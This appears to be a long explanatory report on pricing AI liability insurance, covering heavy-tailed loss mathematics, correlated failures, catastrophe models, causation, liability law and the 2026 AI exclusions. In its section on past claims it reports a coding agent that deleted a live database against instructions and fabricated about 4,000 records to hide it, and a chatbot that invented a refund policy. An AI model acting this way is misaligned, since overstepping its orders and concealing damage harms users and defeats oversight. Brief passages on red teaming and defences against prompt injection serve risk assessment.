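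The standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses on record. The analyst divides each of these losses by the smallest of them, takes the logarithms of the results, averages them and divides 1 by that average to estimate the index. Suppose the five largest losses are $10 million, $12 million, $16 million, $25 million and $80 million. The estimated index is 1.37, and the layer's expected loss is $0.66 million a year. If the largest loss had been $400 million instead, the index would be 0.95 and the expected loss $2.73 million. Changing that one claim roughly quadruples the price of the layer. Chen and Wang say analysts usually take the top 1 to 5 per cent of a sample, so an analyst would need 100 to 500 recorded claims to use even these five losses.

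### When the average is infinite

At an index of 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite average. Stacking layers, each ten times as large as the one below, shows why: $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, $1 billion to $10 billion, and so on. By the layer formula, each layer's expected loss is 10^(1−*α*) times that of the layer below. With an index of 2, each layer's expected loss is a tenth of the last, and the total quickly approaches a finite limit. With an index of 1, every layer has an expected loss of $2.3 million a year, so the total grows without limit as layers are added. With an index of 0.7, each layer's expected loss is about twice that of the one below.

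A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, so the premium is finite whatever the index. Chen and Wang accept that no real loss can be infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that results can depend heavily on where an analyst cuts the tail off. With an index of 0.7, expected losses above $10 million come to $23 million a year if the analyst cuts the tail off at $10 billion, and $102 million if the cut-off is $1 trillion. With an index of 2, both cut-offs give about $1 million.

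Indices this low are fairly common in published studies. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. They chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models matter, so the list probably overstates how common such low indices are. Swiss solvency rules, for comparison, use default values between 1 and 2 for most kinds of major damage. Still, cyber losses are probably the closest analogue to AI losses, and their estimated tails are among the heaviest listed.

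When the index is below 1, pooling also stops working. Suppose ten insurers each face one such loss and agree to take a tenth of all ten instead. A loss must now be ten times as large to cost an insurer a given sum, but any of ten losses could be that large, rather than just one. With an index of 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare, so the swap cuts the insurer's chance of a very bad year to about a tenth. With an index of 0.7, the larger loss is only five times as rare, so the chance doubles. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that somebody facing several such losses would do best to hold just one, and *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes how researchers have extended such results to other heavy-tailed losses.

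These proofs concern losses with no upper limit. If every policy has a limit of $25 million and the losses are independent, pooling helps again, because no single claim can dominate the total.

### What one shared event does to the premium

So far the losses have been independent. Now suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. Expected claims are $10 million. The insurer also has to hold enough money to survive a bad year, and investors want a return on whatever they put up. Write *P* for the total premium, *E* for expected claims, *V* for the sum the insurer must be able to pay, and *c* for the yearly cost of capital. Investors supply the part of *V* that the premium does not cover, so

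*P = E + c × (V − P)*, which gives *P = (E + cV) ÷ (1 + c)*

The premium would also have to cover expenses. A common choice for *V* is the value at risk, which European insurance rules define as the amount that losses have at most a 1-in-200 chance of exceeding in a year. The cost of capital is assumed to be 8 per cent.

If the claims are independent, more than 19 will occur in fewer than one year in 200, so *V* is $19 million. Suppose only the cause of the claims changes, so that each policy has a 0.5 per cent chance of a claim of its own and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a single event that hits all 1,000 policies. Each buyer's risk is still about 1 per cent.

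| | Independent claims | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10m | $10m |
| Sum the insurer must be able to pay | $19m | $1bn |
| Total premium | $10.7m | $83.3m |
| Premium per policy | $10,700 | $83,300 |

In the second column, seven-eighths of the premium pays for capital that the insurer will hardly ever use. No buyer has become more dangerous, and a buyer could reduce only its own half of the risk by taking more care.

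Selling more policies does not lower the premium when a single event can trigger every claim. With 10,000 policies and independent claims, the premium falls to about $10,200 each, because the law of large numbers shrinks the loading. With the shared event, it stays at $83,300, because the event now costs $10 billion. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) includes this effect in a general model for cases such as cyber insurance, where the insurer may be unable to map the links between its customers. The model adds a separate heavy-tailed loss whose scale grows in proportion to the number of policies.

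Many published pricing models leave out this effect. According to *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review of insurance for electricity networks, researchers often represent premiums with preset loading factors that have little connection to the capital that correlated losses require. A standard 30 per cent loading would give a premium of $13 million in both columns of the table. That is too much for the independent policies, and it would pay for barely a twentieth of the capital needed for the correlated ones.

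The $83 million is probably too high for a large insurer, because it assumes the billion dollars backs nothing else. An average American site with one reactor pays $1.1 million a year for $500 million of liability cover. At 8 per cent on the full amount, the same cover would cost nearly $40 million. The nuclear pool can charge less because its members share each risk, and the same capital also backs their house and car policies, which exclude nuclear accidents. An AI insurer could get the same saving only if a shared failure didn't also cause claims on its other policies. It would lose that saving if one fault produced claims under cyber, professional and product policies in the same week.

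Value at risk can also miss a severe loss that is slightly too rare to reach its threshold. The example doesn't show this because the shared event happens exactly once in 200 years, just often enough to count. If it happened once in 250 years instead, and the buyers' own risk were slightly higher to make up the difference, the insurer could meet the one-in-200 standard with $15 million. Its premium would drop from $83 million to $10.4 million, and the event would bankrupt it. Tail value at risk would still count the event, because it averages losses across the worst 0.5% of years. With the once-in-250-years event, that average is about $803 million, and the premium would be $69 million. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026), which applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, notes that tail value at risk also responds more smoothly to changes in how an analyst fits the tail.

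### Catastrophe models

Insurers of hurricanes and earthquakes also have too few big losses to average, so they use catastrophe models. A hurricane model simulates many thousands of years of storms from past storm tracks and atmospheric physics, so the price can reflect storms that have never occurred. For each storm, the model estimates the wind speed at every insured building, converts it into damage using engineering studies, and applies each policy's deductible and limit. The average over all the simulated years gives the expected annual loss, and the worst one in 200 of those years determine how much capital the insurer needs.

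A very small version for AI might have three events, for an insurer with 1,000 policies.

| Event | Yearly chance | Policies hit | Average claim | Total claims | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update, withdrawn within a day | 1 in 10 | 50 | $0.1m | $5m | $0.5m |
| Attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used tool | 1 in 50 | 200 | $0.5m | $100m | $2.0m |
| Model fault that nobody notices for months | 1 in 250 | 800 | $1m | $800m | $3.2m |

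The total is $5.7 million a year. More than half comes from the third event, for which the insurer has no frequency data. The total would be $3.3 million if the chance of that event were one in 1,000, and $18.5 million if it were one in 50.

The exercise is still useful, because the insurer has to write down what each customer depends on and so finds out that 800 of them would claim together. But the insurer would have to guess the yearly chances, which a hurricane modeller estimates mainly from weather records. The middle steps are harder too. Leung and colleagues point out that hurricane losses rise with a measurable physical intensity, such as wind speed, and that the failure of a shared AI model has no equivalent.

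Trout and colleagues think accumulation is where AI prices are most uncertain and ordinary actuarial methods help least. They want insurers, modelling firms and regulators to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios. Gomes considers calibration the open problem, because there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes to fit a model to, and suggests borrowing from cloud outages, software supply-chain attacks and bad model releases. These are some help, but most cloud outages are obvious and end within hours, while the expensive event in the table causes large losses because nobody notices it.

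Hurricane models are also unsettled. After seven major hurricanes reached the United States in 2004 and 2005, some modelling firms revised their estimates, according to *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011).

### Copulas

In the shared-event example, the event hits either every policy or none. Real dependence is usually partial, and a copula can describe it. The insurer models each firm's losses separately, then converts each firm's loss in a given year into a rank, such as "worse than 99 per cent of that firm's possible years". The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks, so it describes how the firms' losses are related but not how large they are.

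The choice of copula matters most in the worst years. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, and the t copula from the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution. The table compares them for two firms, with a correlation parameter of 0.5 in both cases. The t copula has four degrees of freedom, which control how strongly extremes occur together.

| If firm A has a year this bad | Chance that firm B does too, Gaussian | Chance that firm B does too, t |
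|---|---|---|
| Its worst 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| Its worst 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
| Ever more extreme | falls towards 0% | falls towards 25% |

The bottom row is the upper tail dependence, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines as the limit of this chance as the years become more extreme. An insurer using the Gaussian copula would conclude that the worst disasters tend to hit its customers one at a time, whereas under the t copula they continue to hit customers together.

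The two copulas look much alike in ordinary years, so the insurer cannot choose between them by checking how its customers' small claims move together. It needs data from disasters or a reason to expect a common cause. Renting the same AI model is such a reason, so the Gaussian copula would be a risky choice for firms that do.

### Charging for disagreement

All of this gives an insurer a range of answers, but it has to quote one price. Economists call uncertainty about the probability of a loss itself "ambiguity", and there is good evidence that the people who set premiums charge extra for it.

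In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked professional actuaries to price a warranty covering a $100 computer repair. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) report results for 100,000 warranties with a 1 per cent chance of failure, which makes expected claims $1 per warranty. The table converts the median answers into prices.

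| | Computers fail independently | All fail together or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance well established | $1.05 | $1.22 |
| Chance ambiguous | $2.00 | $11.11 |

If the computers can only fail together, the insurer pays either every claim or none. With a best estimate of 1 per cent for the chance of failure, expected claims are the same whether that estimate is reliable or uncertain. The actuaries nevertheless charged nine times as much when it was uncertain. Only 14 to 22 of them priced each version, so the exact multiple is imprecise, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. The highest-priced case in the table, in which the computers fail together and the estimate is uncertain, is also the one that best describes a fault in a widely used AI model.

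Kunreuther and colleagues then surveyed underwriters, who decide what an insurer will sell. One question described an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million leak, for an expected loss of $10,000. When both figures were well established, the average answer implied a premium of $17,500. This rose to $24,400 when the cost of the leak was uncertain, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance of a leak, and $32,300 when both kinds of uncertainty were present.

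The underwriters were answering a questionnaire, and in practice they may have to match a competitor's lower quote. Only 19 per cent of them replied, and only 9 per cent of reinsurers did in a third survey. The reinsurers' follow-up interviews may be more informative than their numbers. Reinsurers would probably still sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about the odds or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they had not been told something important. An AI developer usually knows much more about its system than an insurer does, so it may be refused cover more often than it is charged a higher price.

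A later experiment is weaker confirmation than it appears. In 2008, Cabantous and colleagues asked 80 American insurers to price $100,000 of damage to a house from flood, hurricane or fire. Some read that two modelling firms agreed on a 1 per cent chance. Others read that both firms gave a range of 0.5 to 2 per cent, or that one firm said 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent. Average premiums were 25 per cent higher for the range and 30 per cent higher for the disagreement than for the agreed 1 per cent.

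However, the midpoint of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so an insurer who was indifferent to ambiguity and averaged the two figures would also have charged 25 per cent more. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but they used an average expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250 (1.25 per cent of $100,000). The median premiums rose by 50 to 92.5 per cent, which averaging cannot explain, so some aversion to ambiguity probably remains, though it isn't visible in the headline figures.

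Something similar may explain part of the earlier results. When experts disagree widely about a probability estimated at 1 per cent, the true value can be several percentage points higher but at most one point lower, so an underwriter who considers the whole range will arrive at an average above 1 per cent.

Ambiguity about the risk is a legitimate reason for the rest of the loading. *Ambiguity and insurance* models an insurer that maximizes profit while keeping its chance of ruin acceptably low, and that considers the range of estimates of that chance. Such an insurer will generally hold at least as much capital when its business is more ambiguous. In the shared-event example, if one expert estimates that the event happens once in 250 years and another once in 125, the insurer needs $15 million in capital under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second. A cautious insurer holds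 the $1 billion and charges its customers for the cost of holding it.

Part of the loading may also be accidental. Kunreuther and colleagues found that actuaries often raise a price for uncertainty before passing it on. In the margin, one actuary multiplied by 1.25 and labelled this a "conf factor". If an underwriter then adds 50 per cent for the same uncertainty, the customer pays 87.5 per cent extra. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that each person in the chain disclose such adjustments to the next.

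### The dismal theorem

An insurer can limit what it pays, but society bears the full loss from a catastrophe, however large. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in his "dismal theorem" that this can make the expected loss infinite.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with an analyst who knows the shape of a distribution but has to estimate its spread from limited observations. If the distribution is normal and its spread is known, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If the analyst has estimated the spread from ten observations, using a standard uninformative prior, predictions follow a Student-t distribution and the chance is about one in 3,700. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the normal curve's.

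The same thing happens with insurance claims. Actuaries often assume that the logarithms of claims follow a normal distribution. The expected claim is finite if they know the distribution's spread, but if they have to estimate the spread and properly account for their uncertainty about it, the expected claim without a policy limit is infinite. This is true even if they have data on thousands of claims and none was especially large.

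Weitzman himself calculates how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that might be ruined. With a standard measure of welfare, in which each unit becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing, the answer is infinite. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable result.

Most critics accept the mathematics but dispute the assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) shows that an infinite expected loss requires both a heavy tail and a welfare measure that treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society with such a measure would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a hit, and no real society does this. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck) finds that the expected loss is finite if the value of an extra unit of consumption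 has any upper bound. In some cases a thin-tailed distribution then justifies more spending on prevention than a heavy-tailed one.

Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, object instead that an infinite value on the first unit set aside for the future means only that society should set something aside, and that the best total amount is still finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that this line of criticism assumes the protection is certain to work. If a catastrophe remains possible whatever society spends, the infinity can return. Millner considers only the objection to the welfare measure robust, and that objection leaves open how bad a catastrophe is. Weitzman answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that the practical implications are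 roughly similar whichever way one sets up the mathematics.

The theorem does not stop an insurer from pricing a layer with a fixed top, since the most the insurer can pay is finite. Nordhaus's distinction between weak and strong tail dominance is more useful here. To apply it, the insurer repeats a calculation while including rarer and rarer events, and checks whether the answer settles down. In the Pareto example with an index of 2, the answer settles quickly, and the layer from $100 million to $1 billion contains 90 per cent of all expected losses above $100 million. With an index of 1.1, it settles very slowly, and the same layer contains only 21 per cent, so even a perfectly priced premium for that layer would leave out nearly four-fifths of the expected losses above $100 million.

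## AI claims so far and the difficulty of assigning cause

Nobody has last year's total claims for AI systems or the number of systems, so an insurer can't calculate average claims per system as it can for paint factories. The public record consists of lawsuit counts, collections of news reports and a few settlements, and most of it includes no dollar amounts.

AI lawsuits are clearly increasing, but counts of them differ. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140 per cent from 2024. Insurance Journal reports that the insurance broker Gallagher found a similar rise of 137 per cent, and a rise of 978 per cent since 2021. A database at George Washington University is much smaller. After removing duplicates and suits over older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, Trout and colleagues counted 173 suits in it filed from 2023 to 2025.

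Many of these suits are unrelated to accidents. In Gallagher's study, patents and copyright account for 23 per cent of cases. Another 10 per cent are "personal injury" claims, but Gallagher uses the term for privacy violations and misuse of personal data.

The amounts paid are mostly secret. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers who had killed or harmed themselves, and did not disclose the terms. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a sum that is public because a court had to approve it. But that case was about how a company obtained its training data, so it is little help in pricing the mistakes of a deployed system.

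The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from news reports, includes failures that never reached a court. Trout and colleagues say public collections like this lack the detail needed for pricing. Developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but little reason to share them.

### Are AI systems becoming safer?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has tried to work around these gaps by comparing growth in incidents with growth in use. Its incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, similar disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent, text processed, and business spending on AI models, which has double weight. Both indices start at 1 in 2023.

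By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had therefore grown by roughly 100 per cent a year and usage by roughly 350 per cent, so

*incidents per unit of use = 3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196*

That is a fall of about 80 per cent in two years. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent.

This check can't detect a bias that affects the incident data generally. Trout and colleagues suspect that newspapers report a shrinking share of AI failures as the technology becomes routine, which would make AI look safer than it is. The incident index also mixes actual harm with banned accounts and unproven allegations. It has only three annual points, and some of the 2023 data are missing.

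The companies' disclosures include harm they prevented, which inflates the incident count. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative. But each series is measured against its own starting value, so overcounting by a constant proportion cancels out. The result is conservative only if prevented harm grew faster than actual harm.

The appendix's one comparison within a single company shows a smaller improvement than the full index, which fell by an average of 56 per cent a year. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports fell by about 12 per cent relative to messages. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, in which case the true improvement was larger.

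AIUC has a commercial interest in the result. It offers AI liability cover of up to $50 million, tied to an audit against its own safety standard, according to Leung and colleagues. Three people who wrote the report containing the index, including Trout, work for the company. They disclose this and say the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

Even if the index is right, insurers pay for incidents, and the number of incidents nearly quadrupled. Their cost also matters. If the average incident cost five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the expected loss per unit of use did not fall.

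Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. They start with an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022, for which a Canadian tribunal awarded the passenger about C$812. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after being told to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the damage. The same year, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies, which Trout and colleagues expect could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

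These are selected cases, and some of the sums are only alleged. The largest recorded loss also tends to grow simply because there are more losses. If AI losses followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, nearly four times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss nearly four times as large, even if no incident had become more dangerous. The better reason to expect larger losses is that AI agents such as Replit's can take harmful actions like deleting a database, rather than only giving bad advice as Air Canada's chatbot did.

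### Tracing one mistake

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to handle repair requests at night. An application developer built the agent on a model that it rents from a model provider. A tenant, the user, writes that an alarm in the hall keeps beeping. The agent assumes the battery is low, books a visit for the following week and closes the request. But the alarm has detected carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, and the gas leaves a neighbour upstairs with brain damage. The harm comes to $4 million.

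Several explanations are possible. The model may have misread the message. The developer may have told the agent to limit emergency call-outs, or the landlord may have stopped paying someone to check its decisions. The tenant could have mentioned that it was a carbon monoxide alarm. All four may have contributed.

An investigator with good logs could see the tenant's message, the agent's instructions, the model version and every action the agent took. Trout and colleagues warn that without such logs, the insurer's claims staff would have little evidence except the policyholder's account.

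To find out why the agent made its mistake, an investigator can rerun the tenant's message, first on the model alone and then with the developer's instructions added. Each test needs many runs because a model's answers vary. Here are some invented results.

| What the investigator runs | Emergencies missed in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 10 |
| The model with all the developer's instructions | 300 |
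| The same, without the line about call-outs | 12 |

The line about call-outs looks responsible. A rough estimate of the chance that the developer's instructions made the difference is

*(300 − 10) ÷ 300 = 97 per cent*

If the model alone had missed 200 emergencies, the figure would be only 33 per cent. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, so the claim against the developer might fail even though its instructions had raised the risk by half. The same problem arises when a worker develops cancer after exposure to a chemical. Courts often ask in these cases whether the exposure at least doubled the risk.

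The test may fail if the provider has withdrawn the model, or if a web page that misled the agent has since changed. Trout and colleagues think it is impractical for now to examine the model's internal workings, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and providers want to protect trade secrets.

Few claims will be large enough to justify this much work. Companies may also prefer not to know the cause, or at least not to write it down. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that firms hide investigators' findings so that the findings can't be used to prove negligence.

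### Who pays the neighbour?

Under negligence law, the neighbour has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Blaming the software is unlikely to help the landlord, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the landlord could argue that the agent missed fewer emergencies than the night staff it replaced, and would owe nothing if a court agreed that using it was reasonable.

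Product liability doesn't usually require proof of carelessness, but the neighbour has to show that the product was defective. In American design cases, this often means identifying a safer design, such as an instruction to treat every alarm as an emergency. It is also unclear whether an AI system counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's app to proceed, but the parties settled before trial.

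European law will be clearer. A directive covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect or its effect if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so it would help the neighbour more than a business that lost contracts.

Contracts then determine how the firms divide the loss. Suppose the landlord pays the developer $30,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, a common term in business software. If the landlord pays the neighbour $4 million, it can recover only $30,000 from the developer. An indemnity, a promise to reimburse another party, could let the landlord recover more, but AI companies' best-known indemnities cover copyright claims.

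| Party | Negligence | Product liability | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Liable if it released the model carelessly and could foresee this kind of harm | Possibly liable, as the maker of a faulty component | Probably disclaims liability for its customers' products |
| Application developer | Liable if its instructions were careless | The most likely defendant | Owes the landlord up to $30,000 |
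| Landlord (deployer) | Liable if it should have kept someone checking | Probably not liable, since it did not sell the agent | Bears what it cannot recover |
| Tenant (user) | Perhaps liable for a small share | Not liable | Owes the firms nothing |

The neighbour signed none of these contracts and can sue the developer for the full $4 million. But if a court assigns the developer 60 per cent of the blame and it is bankrupt, it cannot pay its $2.4 million share. Some American states would let the neighbour collect that money from the other liable firms, while others would make each firm pay only its own share. So an insurer covering the model provider also has to consider whether the provider's customers can pay.

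### No-fault payments and channelling

A no-fault law, like those for workplace injuries, would pay the neighbour a fixed benefit, but it would have to define an AI injury. Workers' compensation covers injuries that arise from the job, which is usually a fairly clear boundary. In this case, an AI agent delayed a repair, but a boiler produced the gas. If the law covered every injury in which AI played some part, it would pay for many injuries caused mainly by faulty boilers. If it required AI to be the main cause, investigators would again have to run the tenant's message a thousand times.

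Fixed benefits are also harder to set for some losses in AI suits, because a legislature can put a price on a lost hand more easily than on the harm from a false statement about a solar company. The legislature would also have to decide which firms pay into the scheme. Charging the landlord would do little to improve instructions that only the developer can change.

At present, three insurers might each hold a reserve for the same injury. Channelling liability, as nuclear law does, would make one party liable for every claim.

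Choosing that party is difficult. The neighbour can easily find the landlord, who decides how to use the agent but can't inspect the model and may not have $4 million. Unlike a reactor's operator, the landlord may have done no more than click to accept the terms. The model provider probably has the money and can correct a fault for all its customers, but it can't see how each landlord has set up the agent. Its insurer would also take on claims from every business using the model. If the developer had used a freely downloadable model, there might be no provider to charge.

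Channelling would not settle whether the agent caused the injury either. For everyday accidents, the most workable version is probably to require the deployer to carry insurance and pay first, then let it recover money from the developer or provider if they were at fault. The companies would still argue about instructions and model versions, but the neighbour would not have to wait for the outcome.

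Trout and colleagues also think clearer liability statutes could help. They warn against giving firms blanket immunity for passing a certification, which would be a crude replacement for liability insurance.

### Cover that nobody priced

Today, the neighbour's claim would probably go to the landlord's general liability policy. The insurer may have based the premium on the number of flats, without asking about AI. If the policy never mentions AI, the cover is called "silent". Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026.

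Different AI failures fall under different insurance policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that directors' liability insurance may apply if a company exaggerates what its AI can do, and that cyber or property insurance may cover a failed logistics platform. Leung and colleagues point out that which policy applies often depends on how someone describes the cause. A fake video of a chief executive could lead to a crime claim or a cyber claim, and a court filing with invented citations looks like ordinary professional negligence.

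Underwriters may be too relaxed about these risks. In a survey at Lloyd's, nearly half of underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different businesses, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware caused large losses in 2017, Lloyd's began requiring insurers to state whether their property policies covered such attacks. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are now adding explicit AI cover, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

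### The 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) |
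| ISO form CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims over the use, deployment or development of AI, under policies for directors, professionals and people who manage benefit plans |

Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that the ISO forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The word "responses" could lead to disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a vision system that wrongly approves thousands of defective parts. The system produces no text or images, but an insurer might argue that its "pass" verdict is a response.

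Nobody seems to know how many insurers use these exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to the end of July, and 2,369 of them were in force. These are state-level records, so one insurer can account for dozens. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made more than 60 per cent of the filings in an earlier analysis. About 40 per cent of those filings were for policies that pay only after another policy reaches its limit.

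Regulators had rejected less than 1 per cent of the filings in that analysis, usually because the wording was too broad or the definition of AI was inadequate. But insurers don't have to use a form once it is approved, and many file forms just to have them available. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

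In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters. Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies and many have lost AI cover anyway. The claim is plausible, but the filings alone can't confirm it.

### What counts as "arising out of" AI?

The broadest ISO form excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read those words as requiring only a loose causal connection, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies. In July 2026, Insurance Journal reported that the AI exclusions had no leading case yet.

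If the landlord's policy contained this form, the insurer would argue that a correct answer from the agent would have prevented the injury. The landlord would reply that the injury arose out of a boiler. The insurer probably has the better argument, because the agent's decision delayed the repair.

The case is harder if a human dispatcher made the mistake after using AI to translate the tenant's message, or if a technician had used AI two years earlier to draft the boiler's inspection schedule. Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply. The law firm Lathrop GPM also warns in *The AI Coverage Gap* that incidental use may be enough, even if the tool belongs to another company. Read that broadly, the exclusion could eventually remove much of the cover an ordinary business thinks it has.

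The exclusion also means that the landlord has to blame the boiler to keep its own insurance, even though it has to argue that the agent caused the injury if it wants to recover money from the developer. The neighbour's lawyer, who would like the landlord to be insured, may leave the agent out of the complaint altogether. The insurer would then record another boiler accident, and the $4 million claim would be missing from the record of AI losses.

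## Pricing an AI system from tests and usage records

An insurer that waits for enough AI claims to average will end up with figures for models that nobody uses any more. At an industry panel covered by The Royal Gazette, Freddie Scarratt of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked whether underwriters should study lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Several new insurers have chosen to stress-test. Nuclear insurers could inspect a pump, but they could not run repeated experiments to find out how often a reactor core would melt. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that an AI system is much easier to experiment on, because testers can attack a live one repeatedly and quite cheaply.

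### From a test score to a price

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a formula that can take test results in place of past claims:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance that one action leads to a claim, and exposure is the number of actions. Multiplied together, they give the expected cost of claims. The next three factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one fault affects many customers at once.

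To illustrate the formula, suppose a bank's AI agent takes 2 million actions a year, one action in 500,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 4 claims × $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Better safeguards than average | × 0.9 | $180,000 |
| Financial services, a risky sector | × 1.3 | $234,000 |
| Accumulation | × 1.5 | $351,000 |
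| Profit margin of 10 per cent | ÷ 0.9 | $390,000 |

The formula has no term for expenses, so unless the insurer includes them in another factor, it must pay for salaries, testing and claims handling out of the $39,000 margin.

The resulting price is at least one that a buyer might pay. For a policy with a $25 million limit, the premium would be about 1.6 per cent of that limit. Trout gives typical figures of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber policies and 0.3 to 3 per cent for policies that cover technology companies' professional mistakes.

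Insurers can estimate some of the inputs to a price without data on past AI claims. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal bill as an employee who does it. They would like to measure exposure by actual use, such as the number of calls a firm makes to a model, instead of the usual revenue and company size. Car insurers already do something similar with devices that record driving.

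The system factor works like the schedule rating of factories. An agent that can move money should cost more to insure than one that only recommends a payment, and an agent with strong defences should cost less. Some defences against hidden commands in a web page look for suspicious text, which a clever attacker can disguise. Others separate the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads, so that it doesn't treat text on a web page as a command. Trout and colleagues want a larger discount for this second, stronger design. They note that cyber insurers offer up to 25 per cent off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent after engineering reports.

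Probability is the hardest term to estimate. If one action in 100,000 leads to a claim, instead of one in 500,000, the bank's premium rises to $1.95 million.

### What a test would have to show

Trout and colleagues want insurers to estimate that probability with performance evaluations, in which testers give a system tasks like the ones it will do at work and count the failures. They also recommend benchmarks, which give every model the same questions, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Red teaming is better suited to estimating how bad a failure could be. For groups of agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the mistake.

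By the rule of three, an insurer needs about 1.5 million trials without a claim-causing failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such failures is below one in 500,000. The bank's agent would take nine months to do that much real work. A system whose true rate is exactly one in 500,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 1.5 million trials, and it would need a rate of about one in 2.2 million to have an even chance.

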